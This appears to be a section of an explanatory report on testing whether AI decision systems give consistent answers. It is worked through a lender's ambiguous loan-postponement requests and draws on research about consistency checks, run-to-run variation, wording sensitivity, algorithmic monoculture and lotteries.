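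For most of the tests, someone has to decide which details are relevant, and the policy's owner should do this before seeing any results. The lender has already decided that a borrower's trade doesn't affect whether a lay-off is temporary. But a change that looks trivial can matter. If the hotel cook who applied on 10 December were due back on 20 March instead of 1 March, the gap would be longer than three months and the policy would require the opposite answer.

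The precedent test comes closest to needing a label, because deciding that a ruling covers a new request nearly decides the request. No ruling settles the 14 open requests, so the lender can't use this test on them, but it can use practice requests, such as one with a photograph of an injury and a client's email about the lost work.

Some answers contradict each other as a matter of logic, such as "the policy requires granting this request" and "the policy requires refusing this request". Other contradictions depend on the policy. This policy counts documents in the borrower's favour, so adding a doctor's letter that confirms the borrower's account should never turn a grant into a refusal.

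### Finding mistakes without knowing the right answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a general method for testing AI systems whose decisions people cannot easily check. They adapted it from metamorphic testing, in which programmers check whether the results of several runs of a program fit together. Each check has the form

if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

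Here x₁ and x₂ are inputs, f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the system's answers, P is a relation between the inputs, and Q is the relation the answers should have when P holds. For the lender, P could be "the files differ only in the borrower's name" and Q "the answers are the same".

The researchers first tried the method on chess. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, usually gave equivalent positions similar evaluations. But in rare cases, its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69% when they rotated or mirrored the board in a way that made no difference to the game.

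In their legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects based on their criminal records. The researchers made ten altered versions of each record, each clearly better or clearly worse than the original. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one. A reviewer can tell that these two decisions are inconsistent without knowing whether the suspect deserved bail.

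A second legal test used a smaller model that predicted violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed only predictions that were already close to 50%. But when the researchers reworded the fact the model had given the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. A lender should therefore reword the sentences that most affect a decision, not only the borrower's greeting.

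Fluri and colleagues assume that every question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it, so if two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. That assumption does not hold for the lender's 14 open requests. If a system switches between "grant" and "refuse" on one of them, this shows only that borrowers with equally good requests would get different treatment. The system may not have misread the request.

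Improving one kind of consistency may not improve the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two forecasts fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of questions, but serious differences between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The researchers also warn that a model which passes every check may still have faults the checks missed.

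*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with a set of questions that resolves in 2028. An earlier version of the paper measures the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on it. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader could sell a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The larger the guaranteed profit, the less coherent the forecasts. A lender whose system only grants or refuses loans has no such prices and would have to count contradictions instead.

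### Asking the same question twice

Language models can give different answers to identical text. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judge models' scores varied between runs and were almost arbitrary in the worst case. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 judge models rate the same responses ten times each. The most stable judges gave their most common rating 70–80% of the time, and the least stable 40–50%.

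Girrbach and colleagues ran the model judges at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing words. Setting it to zero does not guarantee repeatable answers, though many developers assume it does. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this on 500 US appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarise the facts and both sides' arguments, then asked three other models 20 times each which party should win. At temperature zero, Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

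A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighted the arguments differently from run to run, much as the lender's raters do when they have different aims.

Those models date from 2024, and later ones have mostly been more consistent. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models ten times at temperature zero on standard comparisons of chatbot answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where it changed any verdict, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight was affected.

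Newer tests also find most of the instability in close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. In one test, Jev's verdict changed at least once over five runs on about 3% of the pairs, and its average probability for each of those pairs was between 40% and 60%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five such models twice on 50 questions. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96%.

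A lender that tested repetition only on easy requests could therefore get a reassuring result that would not hold for its 14 open ones.

### Changes that should make no difference

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested models on a task similar to the lender's. Priest had two models rewrite US consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social class, and told them to keep every fact. Three systems then decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. The results below come from 1,000 complaints Priest held back for the final test.

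| System | Pairs of versions where only one got money | Complaints where some versions got money and others did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The percentages in the middle column look small partly because the systems seldom awarded money. GPT-4o-mini did so in 8.6% of decisions. When it awarded money for one version of a complaint, it would have awarded none for another version about 22% of the time. For GPT-5-mini, the figure is about 28%.

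Average differences between groups were much smaller. Older, better-educated and higher-class styles got slightly better remedies, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. A test that compared only the group averages would have missed most of the instability, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and class, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions detectably more stable. Bias against a group and sensitivity to wording are different faults, so fixing one may not fix the other.

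Two checks in the study are worth copying. In the first, two other models checked a sample of the rewrites for changes to important facts, and flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of them. Removing the flagged versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so altered facts probably explain little of it. In the second, Priest resubmitted identical texts to GPT-4o-mini, and 2.8% of the decisions changed. Without this check, a tester would attribute to the wording some changes that happen even when the text stays the same.

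The order in which a model sees two options can also change its choice. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two judge models compared research ideas, then compared them again in reverse order. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89.0% of its decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 80.3%. On significance and clarity, Claude Opus 4.8 kept only 72–76%.

Models do much better when the law supplies an answer. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) took an experiment first run on human judges and repeated it on language models. The experiment varied the court, the place of an accident and how much sympathy a party deserved. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, regardless of these details. Llama 4 Maverick followed it in 75% of cases, which was still more often than the judges did. This is good evidence that a strong model can ignore irrelevant details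 when a rule settles the case. It is weaker evidence about the lender's open requests, where the policy supports either answer and a small detail may change the decision.

### Whether ambiguous rules cause the variation

To find out why their Reddit auditor changed its ratings, O'Herlihy and Català tested it on 100 contested cases, half of which had already received changing ratings in a preliminary test. The auditor rated each case 1,000 times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 400,000 runs. At the lowest temperature, it rated 44 of the 100 cases defensible in at least a tenth of the runs and indefensible in at least another tenth.

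The unsteady cases varied 1.63 times as much as the steady ones at a temperature of 0.1, and still 1.52 times as much at 1.0. If random word choice had caused the variation, the higher temperature should have made the steady cases nearly as variable as the unsteady ones. O'Herlihy and Català conclude that the variation came mainly from ambiguous rules.

The experiment shows that some cases are persistently harder for this auditor. It can't show whether the rules or the auditor is the cause, because a model that has trouble with sarcasm would also be inconsistent on the same posts every time. The legal questions offer a partial check, since different models should be inconsistent on the same questions if ambiguity in the law is the main cause. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's data, all three models gave unstable answers to 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, but most instability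 was specific to one model. However, every question in that set had divided a panel of judges, and adding easy questions would probably have increased the overlap.

The lender can test whether unclear wording caused the inconsistent answers by clarifying a rule and submitting the same files again. It should also resubmit them under the old wording on the same day, to rule out a change in the model. If the answers are more consistent under the new wording, the old wording was at least part of the cause.

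O'Herlihy and Català also report that the decisions to approve or remove posts never changed at the lowest temperature, even though the reasoning was unstable in half of the cases. This may be weak evidence of consistency, because the auditor only assesses decisions another model has made, so the decisions may have been unable to change.

### Testing the lender's two systems

Fourteen of the lender's requests have two defensible answers, and the lender makes four variants of each. One changes the borrower's name, one the borrower's trade, one the order of the attachments, and one the wording of the request. The head of lending policy has confirmed in advance that none of these changes should matter, and two people have checked that the variants keep all the other facts. Comparing each variant with its original gives 14 × 4 = 56 comparisons for each system.

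| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers | 14 of 56 (25%) | 3 of 56 (5%) |
| Changes expected from random answers | 49% | 34% |
| Fewest requests that could be affected | 4 | 1 |

The middle row accounts for how often each system grants requests, as kappa does for raters. System B granted 11 of the 14 originals, so two answers drawn at random in those proportions would differ 2 × (11/14) × (3/14) = 34% of the time. B's actual rate was 5%, so its high grant rate does not explain its whole advantage over A.

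The 56 comparisons come from only 14 requests, so they are not independent. A's 14 changes might come from one variant of every request or from nearly all the variants of four. The lender should report how many requests were affected and by which kind of variant. If most of A's changes came from varying the borrower's trade, A would be using a fact that the lender had ruled irrelevant. If they were scattered, random variation would be a likelier explanation.

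To separate the effect of the altered details from run-to-run variation, the lender submits each original file four more times, unchanged. If A changed its answer in ten of these 56 repeats, run-to-run variation would explain most of the 14 changes. If it changed none, the altered details would have caused them.

All 14 requests had split the three raters on the lender's staff two to one. If the lender gave each file to one of the three at random, and each rater always repeated their first label, two borrowers with identical files would get different answers 2 × (2/3) × (1/3) = 44% of the time. Both systems do better than this, but the comparison favours them because the lender picked these requests because its staff disagreed on them.

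Neither result shows that B is a good system. A system that refused everyone would have changed none of its 56 answers.

| Test | Result for a system that refuses everyone |
|---|---|
| Repeating a file | Passes |
| Changing an irrelevant detail | Passes |
| Comparing like cases | Passes |
| Adding evidence that helps the borrower | Passes, since no grant ever becomes a refusal |
| Following rulings that require a grant | Fails |
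| Changing a decisive fact | Fails |
| Answering settled requests | At most 94 of 182 right |

The last figure follows from the labels, because 88 of the 90 requests that all three raters granted still have the label "grant". A system that refuses every request therefore gets at least 88 of the 182 settled requests wrong.

To test whether the system responds to a decisive fact, the lender replaces a doctor's "probably" with a definite return date two months away, so that the policy now requires the lender to grant the request. Priest ran a similar check by adding a documented bank error to complaints. All three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to changed facts as to any group's writing style, so the small gaps between groups did not come from ignoring the text. A lender should always pair a test of irrelevant changes with a test of relevant ones.

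### Repeatable, but right?

A system can be more repeatable than a panel of people. Noise audits have found large differences between professionals who judge the same case, while many current models change only a few per cent of their answers on a second run. Repeatability is an advantage, but repeatable answers can still be incorrect, unlawful or unrepresentative.

A system can repeat errors as reliably as correct answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models an official law school admission test five times. The leading models' few mistakes were the same in all five attempts, so a majority vote could not remove them. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) therefore counts repeated correct answers separately from repeated errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 30 questions about contracts 12 times each, under slightly varying conditions, and got 21 of them right every time.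 This count needs reference labels, so the lender can use it only on settled requests.

A system can be consistent and still break the law. If the lender's system refused every self-employed borrower with a thin file and granted the same request from every salaried one, its decisions would be perfectly consistent but would violate the duty to treat the two groups alike. Consistency tests cover only the details they vary, so the lender's four changes would miss this violation, while changing the borrower's employment type would reveal it.

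A consistent answer also doesn't represent the people who disagreed. System B's 11 grants may be closer to the policy specialist's views than to the compliance specialist's, but nobody at the lender decided that the policy specialist's view should prevail. Agreement between several systems would not help much either. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Mao's study of research questions, the two judge models gave the same verdict 82% of the time, including ties, while two human annotators did so 44% of the time. The models agreed with people in about 65% of comparisons.

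### The dispute over whether consistency is desirable

The usual argument for consistency is equal treatment. If two borrowers' doctors both write "probably" and only one borrower gets a postponement, the lender cannot give the other a reason for the refusal. A consistent practice also lets borrowers find out what evidence they need before they apply, and it is easier to review. If a system always refuses when a doctor writes "probably", a borrower can challenge that practice and the lender can correct it for everyone. A borrower whose answer depended on chance can challenge only the outcome.

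In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) question whether an inconsistent decision wrongs the person it affects. In private decisions such as hiring and lending, where no outside rule dictates the criteria, they argue that an arbitrary decision is best understood as one that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A lender that turns away good borrowers for silly reasons loses money, but it has no duty to borrowers to pursue its profits efficiently.

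They give a similar reply to the demand to treat like cases alike. Two people are alike only in relation to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but not at basketball. A selection tool that treats two equally good widget makers differently serves its purpose poorly, which is again the employer's problem.

Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. A decision based on race is wrong because of the reason behind it, whether or not it is arbitrary. Criminal defendants have a right to accurate decisions. An employer who announces its criteria may also wrong applicants who rely on them. This last exception may apply to the lender if it has shown borrowers its written policy. But the policy supports both answers on the 14 open requests, so a borrower could hardly have relied on either one.

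Their main objection is to arbitrary decisions made on a large scale. Suppose the data used to train a hiring model happens to include a few bad employees from one college. The model may then reject everyone from that college. One employer with this prejudice does limited harm, because applicants can go elsewhere. If most employers use the same model, its perfect consistency shuts the same people out everywhere. Competition between vendors may not prevent this, because different models trained on the same data can learn the same accidental pattern.

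A single system would apply one contestable view of the 14 requests to all of the lender's borrowers. With human staff, a borrower whom the compliance specialist would refuse might still get the policy specialist. This variation is also useful because two similar borrowers who compare their answers can reveal that the policy is unclear. If a system always refuses, their answers will match and the problem will stay hidden. The lender can keep track of it by leaving such requests marked as open and checking how the system decides them.

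### When the same people are refused everywhere

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested for such exclusion using 4.2 million job applications that software from one company, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. The software scored people on how they played online games and reused those results when the same person applied for other jobs. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would predict.

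The researchers then calculated how every applicant would have fared with every pymetrics model. Every applicant would have got at least one recommendation if they had applied for every position. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions each before fewer than 0.1% were rejected from every position they applied for, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

In an earlier study, other researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, and the rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The contrast suggests that shared software makes exclusion worse, but it may overstate the effect because real applicants probably differ in ability more than the researchers' applications did. Even independent employers would reject weak candidates more often.

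The pymetrics data also show why consistent software can still face legal trouble. Across all applications, no racial group's recommendation rate fell below four fifths of the highest group's, which is the usual US threshold for closer scrutiny. But in about one in ten individual positions, the rate for Black applicants fell significantly below that threshold.

Buying models from different vendors may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make correlated mistakes. In content moderation, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that models from different companies usually gave the same labels, although each pair also differed systematically. By contrast, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites earlier work in which discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly among human employers, so an applicant might still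 find a fairer one.

A borrower who wants to postpone payments can't shop around like this, because only the lender that holds the loan can agree to it. Shared software would mainly harm people with several loans, who could get the same refusal from every lender. For borrowers with one loan, the lender's own system already makes the final decision unless a person reviews it.

### Abstaining and drawing lots

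A model's prediction in a borderline case depends partly on accidents of its training. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes retraining a model on different random samples of its data and checking whether its prediction for each person stays the same. According to *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024), Cooper and colleagues suggest changing the training to reduce this variation and making no prediction for some people.

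A model that passes the lender's repetition tests can still be arbitrary in this sense, because those tests cover only one trained version. The lender probably can't retrain a system it bought, but it can compare versions from the same vendor. If an update reverses the decisions on many open requests but hardly any settled ones, the earlier decisions on the open requests depended partly on which version the lender bought.

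Abstaining means sending the request to a person, whose answer may depend on who is on duty. Abstaining can also affect some groups more than others. Priest found no such disparity when Jev referred the 20% of complaints it was least certain about, but warns that this does not prove there is none.

Jain and colleagues instead propose deliberate randomness for goods too scarce to give to everyone who deserves them. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea that a person's claim to a good does not disappear when somebody else has a slightly stronger one. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney and have survival chances of 51% and 49%. Always giving the kidney to the first ignores the second patient's claim, whereas a weighted lottery gives both a chance and slightly favours the stronger claim. Also, if several hospitals or employers each hold their own lottery, fewer people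 are turned down by all of them.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery would be very unfair if a patient with a 1% chance of survival won against one with 99%. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving part of the supply outright to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, this reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by over 20% and expected benefit by about 2%. They do not think ordinary human inconsistency has the same effect, because prejudice tends to concentrate human errors on the same groups. They also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant deserves a judgment on the facts of their own case.

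There are also practical objections to lotteries. Participants in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) strongly disliked using random choice to resolve disagreement between models, although philosophers often regard lotteries as fair. A lottery near a cut-off can also create a new kind of arbitrariness. In a research funding example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), one extra point raises a proposal's chance from zero to one third and lowers two rivals' chances from a half to a third. The paper proposes a lottery in which the chances change gradually with the score.

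The lender's case for a lottery is weak because postponements are not scarce in the way kidneys are. Nothing in the example stops the lender from granting all 14 requests. A lottery would make more sense if the lender could afford only a fixed number of postponements each month. It would then have to tell refused borrowers that the decision was made purely by chance, and record every draw so that a reviewer could confirm this.

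A lottery could also supply information that the lender lacks. The head of lending policy left ten of the 14 requests open because nobody knew how often such borrowers recover. If the lender granted similar requests at random, it could learn whether postponements prevent defaults by comparing the borrowers who received one with those who were refused. That would take far more than 14 requests, and some of the refused borrowers would default when they might have recovered with more time. Granting every such request for a year would treat the borrowers alike and still show how many of them return to work, but not how many would have defaulted without the postponement.
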